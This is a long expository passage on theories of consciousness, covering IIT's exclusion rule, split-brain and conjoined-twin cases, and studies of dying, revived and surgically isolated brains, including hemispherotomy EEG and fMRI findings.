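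Tononi also defends the rule by arguing that extra subjects would be superfluous. He says that when two people talk, we assume there are two minds, not a third made of both. Roelofs doubts that common sense supports the rule here, because most people would say that two people in conversation are not integrated enough to form a mind. The question arises for IIT because it sets no minimum φ, so even a system with very low φ would be conscious if nothing excluded it.

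Integrated information theory (IIT) as a whole has had a mixed record in the laboratory. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues tested it against global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the results from 256 people, whose brains the team recorded with three methods. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as someone was seeing something, but the team did not find this. Nor did they find the burst of activity at the front of the brain that workspace theory predicted when the image disappeared. The team declined to declare either theory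 refuted. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for further tests in monkeys and mice.

None of this tests the exclusion rule directly, because a test would require knowing whether half a brain had an experience that the whole did not share, and no report could show that. The mathematics doesn't help much either. The 2026 paper on substrates proves that networks of simple on-off units can satisfy all the theory's requirements, including exclusion, and have arbitrarily large amounts of integrated information. Supporters can take this as evidence that the requirements are consistent, but critics will probably object that a theory shouldn't rank a network of switches equally with a human brain.

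Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, say the theory implies that digital computers would experience next to nothing, even if they ran a faithful simulation of a human brain, because experience depends on how the physical components affect one another, not on what the program computes. They also say that a network in which signals travel only forwards isn't conscious, however complicated it is.

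### Twelve men and one sentence

The alternative to an anti-nesting rule is to accept that a part and a whole can both be subjects. William James gave the best-known argument against building a mind out of minds in 1890, in response to the theory that our minds consist of many tiny feelings. He argued that if twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence, however close together the men stand and however hard each one concentrates. Kant had earlier used a line of verse to present much the same argument for an indivisible mind, though he thought it failed.

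James's example shows that twelve thinkers don't form a thirteenth just by being near each other, but it leaves open whether they would if they were more closely related. Similarly, the fact that twelve bricks in a heap aren't a wall doesn't show that walls contain anything besides bricks and mortar.

Roelofs suggests that the closer relation may be that experiences in a single mind refer to one another. This is similar to how someone who sees only the front of a mug still sees it as a thing with a back. The smell of coffee has a slightly different character when it comes with the sound of rain, because each experience gives some indication of the other. The twelve men's thoughts lack this relation, since nothing in the experience of the man with the fourth word points to the fifth.

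This is a plausible description of how unified experience feels, but it is less helpful to a physiologist because it doesn't specify which connections between nerve cells would make two experiences point to each other. Even if each of the twelve men somehow felt the presence of the other eleven words, one might still ask whether anyone was thinking the sentence.

Roelofs also proposes that a single experience can have more than one owner. If your brain and your whole body both have a toothache, they share one toothache, much as a house and its front wall can share one doorway. Merricks finds it incredible that many thinkers could be sitting in his chair. Roelofs thinks this is because Merricks assumes that each additional thinker would bring a new stream of experience. If nearly all of them share the same stream, having many thinkers in the chair is no stranger than having many slightly different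 sets of atoms that could each count as the chair.

This view makes a severed part's experience less mysterious than any of the anti-nesting rules do. Roelofs compares a person who splits with a rock that breaks in two. Each half of the rock existed before the break, as part of a larger rock. In the same way, each half of Aristotle's insect might have had some of the insect's sensations before the cut, and would keep them afterwards. The cut would end the unity between the halves, but it wouldn't have to create a new perceiver from nothing.

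Roelofs defends only the possibility of this, and doesn't claim that human organs are conscious. A liver and a cerebral hemisphere are both parts of a conscious person, but the view by itself gives no reason to think that either one feels anything. We would need evidence to determine that.

### What panpsychists and cell biologists imply about a corpse

*Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* explains that, according to panpsychism, every physical thing is conscious, consists of conscious parts, or is part of a larger conscious whole. Most panpsychists put people and particles in the first group and tables and heaps in the second, because the particles in a table may have some very simple experience although the table has none.

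If all matter has some feeling, a corpse would seem to be like a table, in that its parts feel but the whole does not. Alfred North Whitehead, who worked out one of the most detailed theories of this kind in the 1920s, held that the world consists of brief events that each have some feeling. In an animal, one series of these events presides over the rest and draws their feelings together. A stone has no such series. Charles Hartshorne developed the same distinction and thought that a tree's cells might feel while the tree as a whole did not. On this view, the presiding series ends when a person dies. The person's cells and molecules keep whatever feeling they had, but no single subject has all of it. Leibniz had reached a similar conclusion about a dead dog, though he thought the dog's soul survived somewhere.

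A few panpsychists think this is too restrictive. *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* argues that if a person is conscious because he is made of conscious matter, then the same is true of a table, the air in a room and the solar system. A corpse would then have an experience as a whole, and Parmenides would have been right that it isn't completely insensible. But there is no reason to think this experience would include pain, memories or a sense of being buried, which presumably depend on organisation that a living brain has and a decaying one has lost.

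The psychologist Arthur Reber, the plant biologist František Baluška and the physician William Miller argue that all living cells are sentient, but nothing smaller is, and that sentience is as old as life. On their view, a corpse contains sentient things for as long as it contains living cells. In a human body that could be more than two weeks, because some muscle stem cells survive that long. Once the last cell died, nothing in the corpse would be able to feel, whereas panpsychism implies no such end point.

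The evidence that cells are sentient is that they detect their surroundings, respond flexibly and in some cases retain the effects of past events. Pflüger and Lewes had the same kind of evidence for sentience in the frog's spinal cord, and it has the same weakness, because a mechanism could do these things without feeling. Even if the cells do feel, it is unclear how this bears on whether the dead man feels anything. He never noticed the feelings of his individual muscle cells when he was alive, and now he has no working brain in which they could combine into a feeling of his.

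Integrated information theory (IIT) has a similar implication, though its supporters would describe it differently. The theory allows consciousness in some very simple systems but not in a mere aggregate such as a heap of sand. As a brain dies and its large complex breaks up, smaller groups of cells that the exclusion rule had prevented from counting as conscious could become complexes themselves. The theory would then imply that a dying brain briefly contains tiny, separate conscious subjects, though none of them would have anything like a thought.

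### Split brains

Surgeons have produced something close to the worked example in living people. In severe epilepsy, they sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, to stop seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere receives most of its visual and touch information from the opposite side of the body, so experimenters can show something to one hemisphere and not the other.

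The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a patient whose doctor asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand pushed them down. When she tried again, her right hand showed three fingers and her left showed one. The two hands began to fight, and she became so frustrated that she cried. The article concludes that each hemisphere can have experiences by itself, and that one is much better at talking.

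Other tests suggest a less complete division. In experiments reported in an Oxford University Press article (2017), patients could report an object wherever it appeared in view and respond equally well with either hand, but they could not compare two objects on opposite sides. The article interprets this as one conscious agent whose perception has split. That is quite possible, but the result could also come from two subjects who share a body and exchange information through the connections below the cortex, which the surgeons leave intact.

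Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, reviews philosophers' accounts of split-brain patients. Thomas Nagel thought in 1971 that these patients have no whole number of minds. Tim Bayne counts one subject, whose consciousness switches between the hemispheres, and Elizabeth Schechter counts two minds in one person. Salisbury defends the view that a patient's consciousness may be only partly unified. A patient might feel anxious while seeing a key on the left, and feel that same anxiety while seeing a ring on the right, without seeing the key and the ring together. On this account, there may be no fact about how many minds the patient has, and it may be useful to count one for some purposes and two for others.

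Putnam's rule gives the worst result. If each hemisphere with its side of the body has the organisation that pain requires, the patient as a whole feels no pain when she burns her hand. Since people can live and feel with only one hemisphere, the same might be true of everybody. Sider's rule hardly applies, because the two hemispheres don't have the same thoughts as the patient or as each other.

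IIT implies that there are two subjects if each hemisphere has a higher φ than the whole brain, and one otherwise. This answer is clear in principle, and clear evidence of a single subject in a fully divided cortex would count against the theory. But the exclusion rule, which forbids overlapping complexes, seems to forbid partial unity too, because the patient's anxiety would have to belong to two overlapping complexes at once. An IIT supporter would have to say that there are two similar anxieties, or that the whole experience is unified but the patient can't report it.

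Partial unity is easier to accommodate if parts and wholes can both be conscious. iCog's *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* suggests that both hemispheres are conscious in everyone, and that the brain they form is conscious because of them and their relations. On this view, split-brain surgery makes the whole less unified without changing the number of subjects. The view fits the mixed evidence, but it would also fit almost any other result, because it allows for both one subject and two.

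### Twins joined at the head

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, have joined skulls and brains, the reverse of a split-brain patient's divided brain. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which pass signals from the senses to the cortex. Their case raises the question of whether two people can have the same experience, whereas the Hensel twins' case raised the question of how many organisms there are.

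The twins' family has reported that one twin sometimes knows what the other is looking at, and reacts to what the other tastes or touches. The twins also have different preferences and can disagree, which makes it very hard to think of them as one person. The reports come mostly from everyday observation, so nobody can say exactly how much passes between the twins.

Putnam's clause works better here than anywhere else. Each twin can feel pain by herself, so the clause implies that the pair is not a third thing in pain, and almost everyone would agree. IIT implies the same as long as each twin's brain is much more integrated than the two brains together.

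A shared sensation is a harder case. Suppose someone pricks Tatiana's finger and both girls feel it. If Roelofs is right that an experience can have two owners, there may be one pain that belongs to both. On IIT there have to be two pains, one in each complex, because no part of the bridge can belong to both complexes. Salisbury asks whether the twins have one such experience or two. It isn't obvious what observation could decide, because both accounts predict that each girl would report pain.

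Whether the twins share one pain or have two would matter more if surgeons ever separated them. If they share one, cutting the bridge would leave each twin with only her own experiences. If they have two, it would only stop one twin's nerves from causing pain in the other. The operation would not create a new subject in either case, unless the bridge or tissue cut off with it could feel. Hemispherotomy raises a similar possibility for a much larger piece of cortex.

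## Dying, revived and isolated brains, 2013 to today

People usually lose consciousness within seconds when blood stops reaching the brain, and the EEG goes flat soon afterwards. *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain* (Borjigin and colleagues, 2013) reported that, at least in rats, a burst of organised activity comes before the flat trace. Gamma waves, a fast rhythm that often accompanies waking experience, rose within 30 seconds of cardiac arrest.

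*Could a final surge in brain activity after death explain near death* reports that the team implanted electrodes in nine rats, recorded them awake and then under anaesthetic, and killed them while they were still anaesthetised. After the last regular heartbeat, gamma waves were closely synchronised across the whole brain and tightly linked to slower rhythms. This fast activity exceeded the levels recorded when the rats were awake. The team concluded that the dying brain can produce "neural correlates of heightened conscious processing", and suggested a link with near-death experiences, the vivid episodes that 10 to 20% of cardiac arrest survivors describe.

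Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath (2013) objected that people also report near-death experiences from operations under general anaesthetic, whereas the anaesthetised rats didn't show the surge until their hearts stopped. If those reports are accurate, such experiences can occur without the surge. They also pointed out that every rat had a surge, although most survivors of cardiac arrest report nothing. This objection is weaker, because people may forget an experience after their brains have been short of oxygen.

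A more basic problem is that the rats were anaesthetised, and so presumably unconscious, when their hearts stopped. Either the surge doesn't require consciousness or dying briefly overrode the anaesthetic. Van Rijn and colleagues had the same problem, because their recordings from decapitated rats looked much alike whether or not the animals had been awake.

### Surges in dying patients

Koch (2023), in *Do not go gently into that good night*, says that end-of-life surges are common in critically ill people. In one series, 46% of those who died had one. Brain-dead patients don't produce these signals, which suggests that the signals come from the brain, although doctors first took them for artefacts.

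Doctors were recording the brain activity of an 87-year-old man with a head injury and seizures when he died of a heart attack. *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* reports that his gamma activity rose after other activity had faded in both hemispheres, then fell when his heart stopped. Gamma waves then made up a larger share of the signal than before, but only because other activity had weakened even more.

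Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023, *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*) analysed recordings from four comatose patients whose families had agreed to withdraw life support. Three had brain damage from an earlier cardiac arrest and one had a large brain haemorrhage. After doctors removed the ventilators, gamma activity rose sharply in two of the patients, within seconds in one case. It rose 2-fold to 391-fold in four regions compared by the team.

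The largest figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because some of these regions had been nearly silent beforehand. More interestingly, activity became coordinated in areas that included the one where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, towards the back of the brain. Some researchers think this "hot zone" is essential to experience, and activity there can predict what people report having dreamt.

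Xu and colleagues say that the surge suggests conscious processing but doesn't demonstrate it. Researchers can wake dreamers and ask what they experienced, but they couldn't ask these four patients, who all died. The surge might also be a by-product of cells failing from lack of oxygen.

Seizures are another possible explanation. Both patients with a surge had a history of seizures, although one had them only during pregnancy. A specialist found no seizure in the final recordings, but electrodes on the scalp can miss seizures in small or deep areas. Movement and muscle activity also contaminated some of the signal. When the team removed the muscle components from one patient's recording, the rise in gamma was smaller, but the increased coordination in the hot zone remained.

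Koch would be more confident that the surges reflect experience if they also appeared in healthy people on high doses of psychedelics, who can describe their experience afterwards. That finding would make the interpretation more plausible, but the same signal might still not reflect experience in a badly damaged brain without oxygen.

Even if these patients did experience something, they were not corpses at the time. The surges began while their hearts were still beating, and the last heartbeat came 10 to 25 minutes after doctors removed the ventilator. The rats are closer to a case of experience in a corpse, since the experimenters counted them as dead from their last heartbeat. A defender of Democritus could say that the rats were still dying, and it is hard to see what the recordings could add to that dispute.

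### The wave that starts the damage

Brain cells can still be alive after the EEG goes flat. *Terminal Spreading Depolarization and Electrical Silence in Death of Human Cerebral Cortex* (Dreier, Major and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened next in nine patients with devastating brain injuries. The patients already had electrodes on or in the brain when their doctors withdrew life support, so the researchers could record signals that scalp electrodes tend to miss. In a typical case, the cortex goes through five stages.

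1. Oxygen falls, and the cortex under the electrodes goes silent more or less all at once. The nerve cells keep their electrical charge, and use less energy because they have stopped signalling.
2. The pumps that keep ions in place use up the remaining fuel. Charpier puts the critical point at 13 to 18% of the normal level of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy.
3. Cells in one or more places abruptly lose their charge, and the loss spreads through the tissue as a wave. This is terminal spreading depolarisation, the "wave of death".
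4. Sodium and calcium accumulate inside the cells, which swell, while the signalling chemical glutamate builds up outside. Lasting damage begins at this stage, and not when the cortex goes silent.
5. If blood returns soon enough, the cells can recharge and survive. Otherwise the wave turns into a long, slow change in voltage as they die.

In these patients, the wave began to spread a median of 3.9 minutes after blood flow began its final fall (interquartile range 2.6 to 6.3 minutes). Dreier and colleagues note that doctors declare organ donors dead between 2 and 10 minutes after circulation stops, so some donors' cortical cells may still be charged at that point. The times aren't directly comparable, however, because blood flow starts to fall before circulation stops.

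The stages don't always come in this order relative to cardiac arrest. In one patient, the wave itself silenced the cortex, and circulation stopped afterwards. *Correlates of Spreading Depolarization, Spreading Depression, and Negative Ultraslow Potential* reports that in four of eight dying rats, the wave began before the heart stopped, and the heart kept beating for a median of nearly 15 minutes after that. Whether the heart has stopped is therefore not a reliable sign of how far the damage has gone.

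The wave shows when time to save brain cells is running out, but it doesn't mark the exact moment when damage becomes irreversible. How much time remains depends on when blood returns and which cells need it. The electrodes covered only a small area of each patient's brain, so the timings may not hold for the whole brain.

The wave usually crosses cortex that is already silent, so there is little reason to think anyone feels it. It is more relevant to whether someone could still wake up and therefore, on McMahan's account, to whether the subject still exists.

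### Pig brains revived after death

In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues restored some functions in the brains of dead pigs. According to Bayne and colleagues, the team removed the intact brains up to four hours after death and connected them to BrainEx, a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Fluid moved through the small vessels again, and the nerve cells recovered some molecular and cellular functions. The team kept this up for several hours and recorded spontaneous activity at synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another.

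Doctors usually give 8 to 10 minutes without blood as the limit for the return of normal brain function. The pig brains went four hours without blood and did not regain normal function, so the result is consistent with that limit. Individual cells could work again, but the brains showed no organised activity as a whole, and their EEG stayed flat.

The solution contained drugs that suppressed nerve firing, so the flat EEG doesn't show that these brains had lost the capacity for organised activity. The experiment can't determine whether the cells would have formed working networks without the drugs, or whether the hours without oxygen had damaged their connections too badly.

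Detached guinea pig brains showed more activity in earlier experiments. Researchers removed the brains, cooled them and supplied them with fluid containing no blocking drugs. Electrical signals passed through chains of several synapses, and connections between cells changed with use, as they do in learning. These experiments make it harder to assume that removing a brain from its body stops all complex activity, but they don't show that the brains experienced anything.

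Bayne and colleagues ask what we should think if someone repeated the pig experiment at body temperature without the drugs and found organised activity. That result would be the strongest reason so far to suspect experience in the remains of a dead animal. In a human brain, it would also make Johnston's remnant person a practical problem. The brain might support the dead person's memories, but an animalist who thinks the organism died with the body would have to say that somebody else had them. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether complex activity would be enough for the same individual to survive, or whether something like a sense of one's own body is also needed.

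### The argument for islands of awareness

A disconnected hemisphere raises the same question in a living patient. Bayne and colleagues' case for taking islands of awareness seriously can be put in five steps.

1. Experience doesn't require input from the senses. People who go blind can still dream in pictures, and stimulating the cortex directly can produce sights, sounds and sensations of touch.
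2. It doesn't require movement. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious although most can move only their eyes, and some lose even that.
3. It can survive the loss of both at once, or nearly so, as it does in dreams and in some people under ketamine.
4. In these cases the brain can usually reconnect with the world, and the person can then report the experience. But the possibility of a later report doesn't seem to be what makes an experience occur.
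5. So a brain, or a large enough part of one, might continue to have experiences after a complete and permanent disconnection.

The fourth step is convincing. If a man dies in his sleep, he still had his last dream, even though he never woke to describe it. Extending the argument to part of a brain is less secure. Hemispherotomy cuts pathways between the cortex and the structures beneath it, but dreamers and locked-in patients still have those pathways. The argument therefore supports experience in a whole detached brain much better than in an isolated hemisphere.

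Some philosophers would reject the conclusion even for a whole brain, because they hold that the body and the environment are part of what experience consists in. Most theories of consciousness allow for islands but differ on where they could occur. Global workspace theory requires activity to spread through circuits in the frontal and parietal lobes, or their equivalents, while under integrated information theory only the way the island's own parts affect one another matters. Bayne and colleagues also discuss organoids, small brain-like structures grown from stem cells, but these are not remnants because they never belonged to an organism.

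Bayne and colleagues hope to detect islands by measuring the complexity of their activity, for example in response to a magnetic pulse. But such a test couldn't show what an island's experience was like, and stimulating a hemisphere prone to epilepsy carries some risk.

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, doubt that the test would mean the same thing for islands as it does for people. A temperature of 40°C indicates illness in a resting person but is normal for many birds. Similarly, a score that separates conscious from unconscious people might not separate conscious from unconscious islands. Researchers would have to recalibrate the test, which requires reports or behaviour that islands can't provide.

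Cecconi and colleagues add that complexity may be necessary for experience but not sufficient. Experience also seems to involve a first-person perspective and a sense of the present moment, and suffering may require a sense that the pain is one's own. A high complexity score wouldn't show that an island had any of these.

Bayne and colleagues reply that a marker of consciousness needn't define it. Crying, for example, is a sign of pain but not the same thing as pain. They also say that anyone who attributes consciousness to animals already applies markers to creatures that can't confirm them, and that islands at least consist of ordinary nerve cells. They favour complexity as a marker because it might explain why experience is both rich and unified.

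The reply works better for some islands than for others. A hemisphere grew as half of a human brain, and researchers can compare it with the other half and with its own activity before surgery, which they can't do with a slice of cortex in a dish. But the objection still has some force, because researchers calibrated the test on conscious people who all still had the inputs that the operation removes. A bird is an easier case because researchers can see whether it eats and flies.

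### Slow waves in awake children

In October 2025 Colombo and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, published the first study to record EEG in awake patients before and after surgery that isolated part of the cortex. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* covers ten children treated at a hospital in Milan. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children, and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side in the other three.

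The children were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording. They lay on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons to keep them still. The second recording took place about seven months to three years after surgery. A neurologist removed the stretches with epileptic activity, leaving at least three minutes of clean signal from each session.

The main measure was the spectral exponent. An EEG contains waves of many frequencies, and the slower ones usually have more power. Plotting power against frequency, with logarithmic scales on both axes, gives a nearly straight line that slopes downwards, and the spectral exponent is the slope of that line. With an exponent of −1, waves at 10 cycles per second have a tenth of the power of waves at 1 cycle per second, and with an exponent of −2 they have a hundredth. A more negative exponent means that slow waves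 dominate more.

The slope is steep in deep sleep, under most anaesthetics and in the vegetative state. It stays closer to its waking value in locked-in patients and in people who dream under ketamine, so it tracks consciousness better than it tracks movement. It also depends less on the total strength of the signal, which helps when the measured hemisphere may have shrunk.

In all ten children, the slope on the isolated side became steeper after surgery and was then steeper than on the connected side. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with those of 44 healthy children recorded awake and during a nap. The slope on the connected side matched waking values, while the slope on the isolated side fell between those for the second stage of non-REM sleep and the third, which is the deepest. In nine of the ten children, the isolated side's value lay outside the waking range, and in the tenth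 it was lower than all but one of the waking values.

The connected hemisphere also lost its links to the other hemisphere, but its activity didn't slow significantly. This suggests that the isolated cortex slowed because it had lost input from the thalamus and brainstem, rather than from the other hemisphere. Animal experiments support this explanation. When researchers cut small blocks of cortex off from the rest of the brain, the larger blocks produce slow waves by themselves.

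But the isolated hemisphere's activity differed from normal sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of healthy sleepers, and it had no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus helps to generate.

People can have experiences even in ordinary deep sleep. Depending on the study, between 12 and 45% of people woken from non-REM sleep could describe a dream. In a large survey, about 70% of reports from the deepest stage were of no experience at all. Activity in the isolated cortex resembles the pattern that accompanies those reports of no experience, with dominant slow waves and little fast activity. Recordings from inside the brain show that nerve cells fall silent during each slow wave, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many theories require for experience.

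People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite very strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area that behaves as if it were awake. The team therefore says only that the findings are consistent with absent or reduced consciousness in the isolated cortex.

If activity in the cortex slowed because the cortex lost its input, the direct stimulation that Bayne and colleagues had proposed might speed it up again. So even if the slow waves indicate that the tissue isn't having experiences now, they don't show that it has lost the capacity for them.

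### Two default-mode networks in one skull

In June 2026 Bauer and colleagues published a study of 26 people who had undergone hemispherotomy in Bonn, half of them before age 12. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of nerve activity. Each person lay still looking at a cross for about ten minutes and was told not to fall asleep, an instruction only the connected hemisphere could follow.

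The team looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together, especially when people daydream, remember or imagine the future. Its main parts are near the midline at the front and back of the brain, and on each side towards the rear. The researchers chose a point in the rear midline region and calculated how strongly its activity correlated with activity in the rest of the brain. A positive correlation means that two places become active together, and a negative one means that one becomes less active as the other becomes more active.

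They could do this for only eight of the isolated hemispheres, because old damage covered too much of the network in the others. In those eight, activity at the rear of the network still correlated with activity at the front, and the positive correlations within the network did not differ significantly from those of 24 healthy people. Activity in the isolated hemispheres did not correlate significantly with activity in the connected ones, so each patient seemed to have two separate networks.

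The negative correlations were significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres than in healthy people, but normal in the connected hemispheres. Earlier studies found a similar loss in patients with disorders of consciousness and in people under anaesthetic. Bauer and colleagues infer that if the isolated hemisphere is conscious at all, it is probably less so than a normal waking brain.

Two patients were also scanned before surgery. Each had one network across both hemispheres before the operation and two separate networks afterwards, in the same places as the halves of the original. In one of them, the link to the front of the isolated hemisphere was no longer visible after five months. If an isolated hemisphere does have experiences, part of what supports them was probably in place before the cut. It remains unclear whether the hemisphere already had experiences of its own at that point.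 Under the exclusion rule, it could have had none while it belonged to a more integrated whole.

Eight hemispheres are too few to establish that the network is unchanged, and they were the least damaged of the 26. The processing also blurred the images slightly, so some signal from the connected side may have leaked across the midline, where two of the network's main regions lie. Signals from the two hemispheres were not significantly correlated, so a large leak is unlikely.

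Bauer and colleagues conclude that the isolated hemisphere meets a necessary condition for consciousness, but not that it is conscious. Even the more limited claim is open to doubt. Colombo and colleagues point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the default-mode network while people have vivid experiences, and that the network can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma. If so, the network's presence is weak evidence about whether the hemisphere is conscious.

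### Why the two results are compatible

The slow waves in the EEG study repeat roughly once a second, whereas the MRI study kept only changes that take about 12 to 110 seconds to complete a cycle. Over those longer periods, two regions can become more and less active together while the cells in both keep falling silent every second or so, so their shared rise and fall does not show that either region is working normally.

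The surgery leaves most of the wiring inside the hemisphere in place so, unsurprisingly, activity in regions that used to work together still varies together. Deep sleep can combine slow waves with a default-mode network, and some stroke patients have both slow waves and weakened negative correlations. An isolated hemisphere might well have all three features. Nobody has yet confirmed this by measuring both slow waves and correlations between regions in the same patient, and the Milan patients were young children, while most of the Bonn patients were adults when scanned.

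Together, the studies make rich, continuous waking experience in the isolated hemisphere unlikely. The EEG result deserves more weight, because the spectral exponent separates conscious from unconscious people better than the default-mode network does. But faint or intermittent experience, like the dreams some people report from non-REM sleep, would fit both sets of results.

Both teams recommend the magnetic-pulse test as a next step, if doctors can do it safely. Colombo and colleagues also suggest testing smell, because some operations leave the nerve pathway from the nose to the isolated cortex intact. Researchers could test whether that cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours. A difference would show that it still processes smells, though people can process a smell without being aware of it. A hemisphere that receives smells is also not strictly an island.
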